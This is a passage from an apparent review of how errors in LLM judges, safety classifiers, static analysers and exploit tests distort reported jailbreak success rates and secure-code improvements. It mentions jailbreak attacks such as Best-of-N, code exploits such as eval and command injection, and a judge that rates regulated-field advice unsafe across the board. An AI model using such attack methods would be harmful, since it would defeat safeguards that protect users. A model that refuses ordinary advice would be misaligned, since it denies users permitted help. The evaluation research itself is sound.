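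The reference labels here are weaker than Gao's or Mu's. Three language models labelled every answer, a fourth reviewed the disagreements, and human experts checked only a sample. The experts checked 20% of the answers on which all three models agreed, so mistakes that the models share could remain in the labels.

### The Coin Flip study

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges are only slightly better than chance at grading answers from attacked models. The study sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, and the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3), either directly or through one of four published attacks. People scored the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The study then compared the human labels with the verdicts of the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard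 and JailJudge.

The paper gives the number of labelled answers as both 6,442 and 6,642. The larger total is correct, because the researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and outside labellers did another 4,272. The paper also reverses two percentages, describing 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are more believable, since the paper also reports that answers become rarer as the score rises from 1 to 5.

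The main comparison uses 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50% of the time and *J* is twice the accuracy minus one. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, so *J* is only about 0.1.

Grading accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 and 58% of those from the larger Gemma. In general, answers from small models were slightly harder to grade.

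A different threshold would not have helped much. The usual test is how often an oracle scores a harmful answer higher than a harmless one, where chance is 50%. On answers from Llama 3.1, JailJudge did so 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Combining judges did not help either. They sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three judges had all misjudged.

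The way the study selected answers explains at least part of these poor results. Most attacks fail, so to avoid labelling thousands of refusals, the researchers first ran a version of StrongREJECT on every answer and had people label only those it flagged. Every harmless answer in the sample had therefore already been misclassified once. If judges tend to misclassify the same answers, this sample will make all four look worse than they would on ordinary output.

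The sample also leaves out every harmful answer that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show how many there were or whether the other judges would have caught them. The HarmBench classifier correctly graded 90% of Gao's answers and 88% of those in JailbreakQR, so its score of 45% to 58% here is better read as its accuracy on difficult cases than in a typical evaluation.

False alarms can distort comparisons between attacks. To correct for them, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In the paper's main example, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

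The correction removes false alarms but does not add the harmful answers that the judge missed. Multiplying the share of answers flagged by the share of flags that are right gives the share of answers that are both harmful and flagged, or *s* × *θ*. This is close to the true rate *θ* only if the judge catches nearly every harmful answer. In Gao's data, the correction turns the HarmBench classifier's 53% into 44%, close to the true 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it turns 8.4% into 7.9%. Gao recommends the same correction and warns that it cannot make up for low recall.

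### Topics on which judges disagree

How often LLM judges agree also depends on the type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six LLM judges the same GPT-4o-mini answers to two groups of requests. One group concerned violence, crime and self-harm, and the other asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

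The judges broadly agreed on violence, but Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the others on advice, where it labelled most of the answers unsafe. Its stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice at all. This policy is defensible, and a rubric whose only criterion is whether an answer is "safe" does not rule it out.

The judges also rated the requests themselves as safe, dual-use or unsafe. None rated more than about 7% of the violent requests as safe. Llama 3.3 rated 81% of the advice requests as safe, while Gemma 3 rated 13% as safe and most as dual-use. The study has no human labels, so it can measure how much the judges disagree but not how often they are wrong.

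Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. The verdicts of Cohere's Command-A on the safety of advice matched across languages 99% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.09, because Command-A gave almost every answer the same verdict.

### Judges built on newer models

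Most of these measurements used older judges. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* date from 2024 or earlier, Gao's three LLM judges are small models from 2024, and the newest judges in the studies by Raad and Vishnubhotla date from 2025. Frontier models from late 2026 are far more capable, so their error rates on ordinary answers could be much lower.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm, but it includes a small test of two LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from models that the researchers had trained with Jev. Jev had confidently passed ten answers that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten.

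Of 40 answers about which Jev was uncertain, 31 were harmless. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 18 of those 31, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 8. This is a clear improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol's false-positive rate of 26% is still high.

Neither result gives a general error rate, because Lee and colleagues chose answers that Jev had missed or found difficult. The ten misses are also open to dispute, because the two annotators agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.21) and did not both call the answer harmful in any of the ten cases. Some of the two frontier models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of borderline answers.

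The study has stronger evidence that different oracles make the same mistakes. On an existing human-labelled test set, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful answers with high confidence. At similar levels of confidence, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30 and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed about three of them. As with CodeQL and Semgrep, adding a second oracle therefore helps less than its own error rate would suggest.

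### Favouritism towards related models

An automated grader's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on harmful requests in English and Hausa, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o re-judge 150 of the answers. Both judges rated 40% of Claude's answers safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers safe and GPT-4o rated 18% safe.

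Said and Sani call this a kinship bias. It would distort the comparison between systems, since Claude leads Gemini 3 Pro by 14 points under one judge and 22 under the other. But the percentages are consistent with about 50 answers per model, so the eight-point difference between the judges is about four answers. Even if the judges disagreed on only those four, all four disagreements would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

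Human experts checked 270 of the Gemini judge's verdicts, but the paper does not break the results down by model, so the checks cannot show whether the judge was too lenient with Gemini 3 Pro. Said and Sani report an overall false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 answers. The judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers and missed about 13% of the unsafe ones.

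Favouritism is difficult to measure because a judge may rate related models highly when their answers are actually better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple comparisons failed to separate bias from real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer to a medical question. Every judge in the study ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Naming the model behind each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. However, the study measured preference between medical answers, and a judge that prefers its own style may still recognise a harmful answer written in that style.

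Studies of safety verdicts have found less favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children, used frontier models to grade answers from the same models and found no strong tendency for judges to give models from their own family a lower failure rate. The comparisons between models also stayed about the same whichever judge graded the answers.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests chatbots as mental health counsellors, compared verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two judges agreed on 60% of the turns written by GPT-3.5 and 62% of those written by Gemini 2.5, which the paper takes as evidence against judges favouring their own model family. This is a weak test, because two judges that each favoured their own family could also agree equally rarely on both models' turns. Across the eight counsellor models, the judges agreed on whether a turn was harmful 41% to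 62% of the time, so the verdict often depended on the judge even without a clear family pattern.

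## What the tools are checked against: exploits, tests and human labels

Mistakes in the reference change an oracle's measured error rates. For code, the most convincing reference is an attack on the running program. Chatbot answers usually can't be tested that way, so researchers rely on human labels.

### Attacking a running program

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has language models write complete web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Models write 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The evaluation starts every program in an isolated container, sends ordinary requests to check that it works, and then sends malicious ones.

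One of the applications is a calculator that receives an arithmetic expression as text. The easiest way to write it is with "eval", a function that runs whatever code it receives. An attacker can then send a program instead of an arithmetic expression, and if the server runs it, the attack has succeeded. Other checks inspect the data the application leaves behind, for example by searching its database for unencrypted passwords.

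*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to 119 smaller tasks. Besides checking the value a program returns, its tests sometimes set a time limit to catch code that hangs on malicious input, or run C programs with a tool that reports illegal memory access. Each task has two working reference solutions, one secure and one insecure, and the security tests must pass only the secure one.

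These tests observe what a program does, so they should give the same result for two programs that behave identically. CodeQL sometimes gives different results for such programs. Peng and colleagues show that its rule for faulty checks on web addresses caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, as long as the effect the attack checks for is a security flaw. That is doubtful for some attacks that try to exhaust a server's memory (CWE-400). *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server handling many legitimate requests also needs more memory, and excludes CWE-400 from its main results.

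Some security tests also accept only one particular fix. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes a task to write a function called "getPickleData". Pickle is a Python storage format that can run hidden code when a program loads it. The secure reference solution rejects pickle data and accepts only JSON, a plain-text format, and code must do the same to pass the tests. A function that read pickle data but blocked everything except plain values would fail, even though it might be secure.

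### What a failed attack leaves open

A program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their score as an upper bound on security. The attacks broke about half of the working programs, and some of the others may also be insecure.

To see how much the original attacks missed, von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new ones for the same 28 applications. The new attacks broke more than twice as many programs as the originals, but failed on 164 that the originals had broken. The original attacks must therefore have broken fewer than half of the programs that the new ones broke.

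In one application, users search for files that contain a given text. The original attacks tried to reach files outside the permitted folder. The new ones also hid a command in the search text, which worked on programs that passed the text to the command line. GPT-5's 164 misses were mostly unencrypted passwords, because it never inspected the database. Apart from the memory attacks, few of the new results seem to be false alarms. One of the researchers read all 71 new attacks and found only one unsound.

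The new tests did not change the ranking of models in the main experiment, but they did change the size of some gaps. In a separate comparison, where the prompt included a general reminder about security, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working, secure programs for 70% of tasks under the original tests and 54% under the new ones. GPT-5's rate fell from 52% to 48%, so Claude's lead shrank from 18 points to 6. Some of this change came from new functional tests, which GPT-5 passed more often than the old ones.

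*A.S.E 2.0* also shows that a single attack can miss flaws. Its researchers wrote variants of their exploits, which broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) examined programs that both Bandit and Semgrep had passed. A language model flagged 394 possible flaws in 235 of them, and attacks fully confirmed 120. The paper warns against treating the unconfirmed flaws as false alarms, since a different attack or environment might trigger them.

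### How missed flaws distort an analyser's error rates

Suppose that 40 of 100 programs are insecure and the exploits break 32 of them. A perfect analyser flags all 40, but a comparison with the exploits gives this table:

| | Exploit succeeds | Exploit fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser flags it | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Analyser passes it | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The eight insecure programs on which the exploits failed now look like false alarms, so the analyser appears to have a false-positive rate of 12% (8 of 68) and a precision of 80%. The correct figures are 0% and 100%.

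The distortion grows with the share of insecure programs. If the exploits break a share *r* of the insecure programs and never succeed against a secure one, the apparent false-positive rate of a perfect analyser is

*θ*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *θr*)

If *r* is 80%, this rate is 2% when 10% of the programs are insecure, 12% when 40% are, and 44% when 80% are. A method that makes a model write more secure code will therefore also make the analyser look more accurate, even if the analyser and the exploits have not changed.

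A worse analyser can score higher than a perfect one. If a second analyser flags only the 32 programs that the exploits broke, it appears to make no mistakes, though it misses a fifth of the insecure programs. This could happen in practice when exploits and analysers concentrate on the same well-known flaws. Vero and colleagues, for example, used the static analyser Snyk Code to help decide what to attack.

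### Why security tests need functional tests

The empty functions that Dai and colleagues found would also survive any exploit. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a program as a success only if it passes both functional and security tests. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 74% to 91% of the benchmark's 450 tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both sets of tests on only 25%.

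Testing both properties on the same tasks can reverse a result. SafeCoder's creators had reported that it made code much more secure without making it less functional, but they measured security and functionality on different tasks. Peng and colleagues tested the same model, CodeLlama, on CWEval:

| | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 30.8% | 13.8% | 45% |
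| CodeLlama with SafeCoder | 15.4% | 7.4% | 48% |

The model wrote only about half as many working, secure programs, even though the last column suggests a small improvement. *SoK* warns that a score based only on working programs can hide this kind of drop.

Functional tests contain mistakes too. Von Arx and colleagues found two faulty ones in BaxBench, including one that treated milliseconds as seconds and so failed nearly every correct program. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that some functional tests in BaxBench and a similar benchmark, DualGauge, use values that break security requirements, so a program can fail because it enforces those requirements. In two DualGauge tasks, the code never ran, but an LLM judge read it and marked every security test as passed.

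Researchers can catch many of these problems by testing the tests. Wu and colleagues inherited some security tests that searched the source code for certain text, so a program could sometimes pass if it contained the right comments. They rewrote the tests and, as a control, pasted the lines of the official fix into the vulnerable program as comments. Any test that passed this program was faulty.

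For *A.S.E 2.0*, a reviewer wrote a second secure solution to each task before seeing the official fix, to check that the tests would accept a different repair. These solutions passed on 143 of 145 tasks. The researchers also tried programs that refuse every request, and had to strengthen the functional tests for six tasks before all such programs failed.

Some flaws are hard to demonstrate by running a program. *SeCodePLT* (2024), a benchmark that mostly relies on running code, uses a static rule to detect weak random-number generators (CWE-338). For such flaws, the reference has some of the same weaknesses as a static analyser.

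### What human labels measure

People can judge flaws that no available exploit would trigger, but how well they agree depends on what they have to decide. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named flaw in each program and agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.94). In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), two experts labelled programs as secure or not secure and reached a kappa of only 0.36, mainly because one was much stricter. The second task is harder because each expert has to search for every possible flaw and decide how serious a weakness must be to count.

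The formula for kappa is:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *CheckerBench* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority of three people on 556 of 600 decisions, or 92.7%. The judge and the majority each said "yes" about 55% of the time, so they would have matched on 50.6% of decisions by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.927 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.85. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) gives the usual labels for kappa, which are "fair" from 0.2 to 0.4, "moderate" up to 0.6, "substantial" up to 0.8 and "almost perfect" above that.

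Kappa also depends on how common the flaw is. If two reviewers each flag 50 of 100 programs and agree on 94, kappa is 0.88. If they each flag only 5 and still agree on 94, kappa is 0.37. The second pair may be just as careful, but they flag only two of the same programs, and most of their agreement is on programs that almost anyone would pass.

Preparing annotators can raise their agreement. In *TerraProbe* (2026), a study of AI-written fixes to cloud configurations, three annotators worked from a codebook with examples and practised on ten cases. Each pair then reached a kappa between 0.75 and 0.81, though on only 30 cases.

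Very high agreement between labellers sometimes comes from discussion. In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024), two researchers sorted the causes of analysers' mistakes. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.5 in each of the first three rounds and reached 1.0 after they discussed their disagreements. The final score shows that they had settled on common definitions, but a new reviewer might still disagree with them.

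Other teams appoint someone to settle disagreements between graders. For *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two authors graded models' answers to security questions, and a senior author settled their disputes. The two graders' kappa was 0.41 on one set and 0.42 on another. This method produces one label per answer, but each disputed label depends on one person's judgement. Lee and colleagues' two annotators agreed even less about whether chatbot answers were harmful, so low agreement is not limited to code.

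In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), an expert reviewed only the code that an analyser had flagged, and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's alerts and 74% of Semgrep's. Because the expert did not review unflagged code, these figures estimate the tools' precision but not the share of vulnerabilities they missed. The expert also knew what the analyser had reported, which may have made confirmation more likely.

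Experts find it especially hard to judge whether testing has been thorough enough. Von Arx and colleagues asked four people to review some of GPT-5's attacks. Going by the published percentages, all four agreed on whether the attack was sound in 27 of 31 cases, but they all agreed on whether it would catch most vulnerable programs in only 7 cases.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

Medical researchers often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no reliable reference. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) describes the common solution, a *latent-class model*, which Hui and Walter proposed in 1980. The model treats the truth about each case as unknown and estimates the tests' error rates from how often they agree.

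For two analysers with sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ and false-positive rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the share of programs that both flag is

*θs*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *θ*)*f*₁*f*₂

One batch of programs provides three numbers: the shares that both analysers flag, that only the first flags, and that only the second flags. There are five unknowns, the four error rates and the true rate *θ*. A second batch with the same error rates but a different true rate adds three numbers and one unknown. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, which allows a solution.

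The formula assumes that the analysers err independently. For instance, Semgrep must be equally likely to miss an insecure program whether CodeQL caught it or missed it. Firouzi and Ghafari's results contradict this. The share of vulnerable programs that both tools caught was 30%, compared with the 18% expected from independent tools of the same sensitivity, probably because their rules cover many of the same patterns.

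To see how much damage this does, take the batch in which reviewers found 39% of programs vulnerable, and imagine a second with 13% vulnerable and the same error rates. Solving the six equations gives these estimates:

| | Value from the reviewers' labels | Latent-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable share, first batch | 39% | 18% |
| Vulnerable share, second batch | 13% (assumed) | 9% |
| CodeQL, *s* | 34% | 79% |
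| CodeQL, *f* | 11% | 7% |
| Semgrep, *s* | 54% | 97% |
| Semgrep, *f* | 32% | 28% |

The model overestimates the tools' accuracy because it treats their overlap as evidence that they are right. It puts *J* at about 0.7 for each tool, when the labels put it at just over 0.2, and it estimates that vulnerable code fell by about a half, when it fell by two-thirds. The estimates reproduce all six observed numbers exactly, so the error can't be detected from the analysers' verdicts. Adding more analysers with the same rules would not help. Three identical tools would always agree, and the model would rate all three as perfect.

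Safety classifiers may break the assumption for a similar reason if their developers trained them on the same data or on labels from the same model. The classifiers that Lee and colleagues compared tended to miss the same harmful answers.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested the assumption on repeated verdicts from the same judge. They had seven open-weight models grade 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each and with three prompts, and compared the results with human labels. The judges tended to repeat their mistakes, so on the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts from one judge gave less information than two independent ones would have. A standard latent-class model overestimated *J* in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, typically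 by about 0.31.

Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between verdicts. On the same balanced questions, the model's 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers contained the correct value about 90% of the time, up from 0%. But the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, too wide to be much use. The model still failed when a judge's *J* was close to zero or negative.

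Simpler statistics that need no labels can fail in a different way, by giving an imperfect judge almost the same score as a perfect one. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a common measure of reliability from a judge's verdicts and got 0.5223. The same measure calculated from the correct verdicts was 0.5231.

For judges with a positive *J*, giving Zhang and Martinez's model human labels for 10% of the answers reduced its average error in estimating the share of correct answers from 12 percentage points to 3. They chose the labelled answers to match the overall mix of right and wrong ones, so a random sample would probably have helped less.

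## How oracle errors change a reported improvement

In Firouzi and Ghafari's check, 39% of programs were vulnerable. CodeQL flagged 34% of the vulnerable programs and 10.7% of the safe ones, which gives a measured vulnerability rate of 19.8%.

The same sum works for any oracle. It flags a share *s* of the unsafe outputs, which make up *θ* of the total, and a share *f* of the safe ones, which make up the remaining 1 − *θ*. The observed rate is therefore

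*p* = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*f*

Collecting the terms that contain *θ* gives

*p* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*θ* = *f* + *Jθ*

The average score rises linearly with the true rate of unsafe code, from *f* for a model that never writes it to *s* for a model that always does. With these error rates, CodeQL's average score must lie between 10.7% and 34%, although the true rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### Equal errors shrink the gain

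If *s* and *f* are the same for the old system and the new one, *f* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

Δ*p* = *J*Δ*θ*

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a judge as a "linear filter" because it multiplies any true difference in rates by its *J*. CodeQL's *J* is 0.233, so if a new method cut the share of vulnerable programs by 10 points, from 39% to 29%, the share CodeQL flags would fall by only 2.3 points, from 19.8% to 17.5%.

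As long as *J* is positive, the average reported change has the same sign as the true change and is never larger in magnitude. If the true change is zero, so is the average reported change. This is the best argument for comparing systems with an imperfect analyser, as Bruni and colleagues did.

The argument holds only on average, and a smaller difference is harder to tell from chance. By a standard calculation, researchers with perfect labels would need about 350 programs from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 39% to 29%. With CodeQL they would need about 4,400. With 1,000 programs from each system, CodeQL would show no improvement, or a change for the worse, about 9% of the time. (These figures treat every program as independent, which is generous when many programs answer the same prompt.)

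Some oracles reduce the reported improvement to zero. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, exploits broke 41% of 166 working BaxBench applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Semgrep flagged 32% of the broken applications and 36% of those that survived, the latter calculated from the published precision. *J* is about −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this size. Some of the survivors probably had flaws that the exploits missed, so the real *J* may be higher. But if it is close to zero, Semgrep's score would barely change however much the model improved.

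Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by *J* or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges identically because it equals (*J* + 1)/2. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best in 75% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for F1, which combines precision and recall.

*J* does not account for noise, though. One of their real examples compares a judge with a *J* of 0.61 to one with a *J* of 0.49, on data where 8.3% of answers broke the rules. The judge with the higher *J* preserves more of a true difference but also raises more false alarms, which makes its score more variable. On data like these, detecting a small change would take almost the same number of answers with either judge.

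### Unequal errors can create a gain or reverse one

A new training method or prompt may change how a model writes as well as how safely it writes, so the oracle's error rates may change too. With a subscript 1 for the old system and 2 for the new one, the reported fall is

*p*₁ − *p*₂ = *J*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) + *θ*₂(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (1 − *θ*₂)(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

Only *J*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) comes from a real improvement. The *s* term is the change in score caused by the oracle catching a different share of unsafe outputs, and the *f* term is the change caused by its different false alarm rate.

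A reported improvement can therefore come entirely from a change in the analyser's errors. Suppose that 39% of programs are vulnerable under both the old method and the new one, but CodeQL's sensitivity falls from 0.34 to 0.24 because the flaws in the new code are harder to detect. The reported vulnerability rate falls by 0.39 × 0.10, or 3.9 points, which is more than the 2.3 points that CodeQL would report for a real 10-point improvement if its error rates were the same for both methods. A reader who assumed equal error rates would conclude that the true rate had fallen by about 17 points.

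False alarms matter more when unsafe outputs are rare. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, a 10-point fall in sensitivity lowers the score by half a point. A one-point fall in the false-positive rate lowers it by 0.95 points, because it applies to the other 95% of outputs.

Oracle errors can also make a method that helps look harmful. When the true rate falls from 39% to 29%, a rise in CodeQL's false-positive rate from 10.7% to 14% cancels the reported gain, and any larger rise makes the new method look worse than the old one. A rise in sensitivity from 34% to just over 42% has the same effect. Sensitivity could rise if a method led a model to write whole web applications instead of single functions, because CodeQL could then recognise where untrusted data enters.

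Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found wrong signs in real data. The test questions were academic, not about safety, but their answer keys make the true gap easy to measure. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and two LLM judges decided whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows how far Gemma 3 was ahead of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points:

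| Subject | True lead | According to Mistral Large | According to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In biology, both judges scored the better model, Gemma 3, well below Qwen 2.5. Mistral Large rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen 2.5's, which added about 19 points to Gemma 3's apparent error rate and 1 point to Qwen 2.5's. The 95% interval for the measured gap runs from −17.3 to −7.9, so more questions would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Some of these rejections may be defensible, since the judges graded the reasoning and the answer key covers only the final choice. If a model reasoned badly but guessed correctly, rejecting its answer would count as a false alarm.

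Even an accurate estimate of the gap can come from large errors that cancel out. Mistral Large measured the gap in law almost perfectly only because it overestimated each model's accuracy by about 39 points.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more vulnerable than the other. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the judge was 80% accurate on both of the equally vulnerable systems but scored them at 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that *s* is 76% and *f* is 16% on the first system, and that they are 90% and 30% on the second. *J* is 0.6 on both, but the judge is more likely to label the second system's responses harmful, whether or not they are. A check therefore has to compare *s* and *f* separately.

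Chouldechova and colleagues also point to published cases of unequal errors. Two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models. This would make Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was. The researchers also suggest that attacks which add strings of nonsense to a request may produce garbled answers that judges wrongly mark as harmful, making the attacks look more effective than they are.

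### A change in the mix of flaws

The most common cause of unequal errors is probably that a method removes some types of flaw and leaves others. An oracle's overall sensitivity is an average of its sensitivities to each type, weighted by how common each type is among the unsafe outputs. A method that changes this mix can therefore change the overall sensitivity, even if the oracle detects each type as well as before.

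Suppose that two flaws each occur in 20 of 100 programs, never together. The analyser always detects the visible flaw, never detects the hidden one, and raises no false alarms. It flags 20 of the 40 vulnerable programs, a sensitivity of 50%. The table shows what it would report for four different methods:

| What the method does | Vulnerable programs left | Programs flagged | True reduction | Reported reduction |
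|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the visible flaw | 20 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Removes the hidden flaw | 20 | 20 | 50% | 0% |
| Halves both flaws | 20 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Replaces every visible flaw with a hidden one | 40 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The first three methods are equally good, but their reported reductions range from zero to 100%. Only the method that halves both flaws leaves the analyser's overall sensitivity at 50%. Removing the visible flaw lowers it to zero, and removing the hidden flaw raises it to 100%.

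Real analysers have blind spots of this kind. In Morkonda and colleagues' study, for example, CodeQL had no query for three CWEs. A method that passes an analyser's warnings back to the model is especially likely to remove only the flaws that the analyser detects, because, as *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* points out, the model gets no feedback about weaknesses the analyser misses.

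Methods also differ in the flaws they remove. *A.S.E 2.0* tested two ways of giving a model security information. CodeGuarder supplies general advice from vulnerability databases, while source-sink slicing finds the relevant checks elsewhere in the same project. The table gives the share of programs that worked and withstood the exploit:

| Type of flaw | No added context | CodeGuarder | Source-sink slicing |
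|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 16.2% | 21.8% | 19.9% |
| Access control | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.3% |

CodeGuarder helped most with memory safety, where general rules carry over from one project to another, while source-sink slicing helped most with access control, where correct code depends on who may do what in that project. An analyser that was better at finding memory errors than missing permission checks would tend to favour CodeGuarder.

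CodeGuarder did better under static analysis, while source-sink slicing did better when the code was tested with exploits. Across all the methods, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.56, so about one pair of methods in five was ordered differently. The paper attributes the difference to static analysis giving good scores to code that merely contains defensive patterns, though the mix of flaws may also be part of the reason.

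Two analysers can disagree about whether code improved. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ code that ten models wrote as a "simple assistant" and as a "secure assistant". CodeQL found 37 types of flaw (CWEs) in the simple assistant's code and 29 in the secure assistant's, while another analyser, Snyk Code, found 10 and 12. Both could be right, since some types of flaw may have disappeared while others appeared. But these counts only cover how many different types appeared across all the code, not how many programs were vulnerable.

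### Halving a rate and cutting it by points

Researchers often report a relative reduction, such as "vulnerabilities halved", instead of a difference in points. Oracle errors affect the two differently. The next table assumes equal errors and a true fall from 39% to 19.5%:

| Oracle | Reported fall in points | Reported relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 19.5 | 50% |
| CodeQL (*s* = 34%, *f* = 10.7%) | 4.5 | 23% |
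| Misses only (*s* = 34%, *f* = 0) | 6.6 | 50% |
| False alarms only (*s* = 100%, *f* = 10.7%) | 17.4 | 38% |

An oracle that only misses flaws scales both scores down in the same proportion, so their ratio is still correct. False alarms put a floor under both scores, which makes the new score too large relative to the old one. With equal errors and a positive *J*, the reported relative reduction is the true one multiplied by

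*Jθ*₁ / (*f* + *Jθ*₁)

With CodeQL as the oracle, the reported relative reduction in vulnerable programs is 0.46 times the true reduction when 39% of programs are vulnerable at the start, but only 0.10 times when 5% are. In the second case, a method that halved the number of vulnerable programs would appear to reduce it by 5%.

Medical researchers have the same problem. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives an example in which the true rates are 10% and 5%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%. These values of *s* and *f* are better than most of the oracles in the previous sections achieved, but the 50% reduction still appears as 31%.

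*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) corrects the results of a sildenafil (Viagra) trial for classification errors. A questionnaire classified 48% of treated men and 14% of men on a placebo as having normal erectile function. It wrongly classifies about 12% of men with a problem as normal, so most of the 14% were probably misclassified. The corrected figures are 43% and 2%. The difference between the groups grows from 34 percentage points to 41, but the ratio grows much more, from 3.5 to nearly 19.

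Relative reductions lose their advantage when the analyser's sensitivity differs between the systems. In the simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, a test with no false positives gave almost unbiased estimates of effectiveness as long as it was equally sensitive in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When sensitivity differed, the vaccine looked better or worse than it was, depending on which group's infections the test caught more often.

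The 56% reduction that Bruni and colleagues reported depends on the error rates of their two scanners. If the scanners had the same error rates on both sets of programs, the true reduction was probably at least 56%. But if the scanners raised no false alarms and their sensitivity fell from 30% to 13% between the two sets, the scanners would have shown about the same reduction even if the code had not improved.

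### Counting any success in many attempts

So far, each output has had one verdict. Tests of attacks on chatbots often make many attempts at each harmful request, and according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the standard practice is to count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* attempts is

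1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

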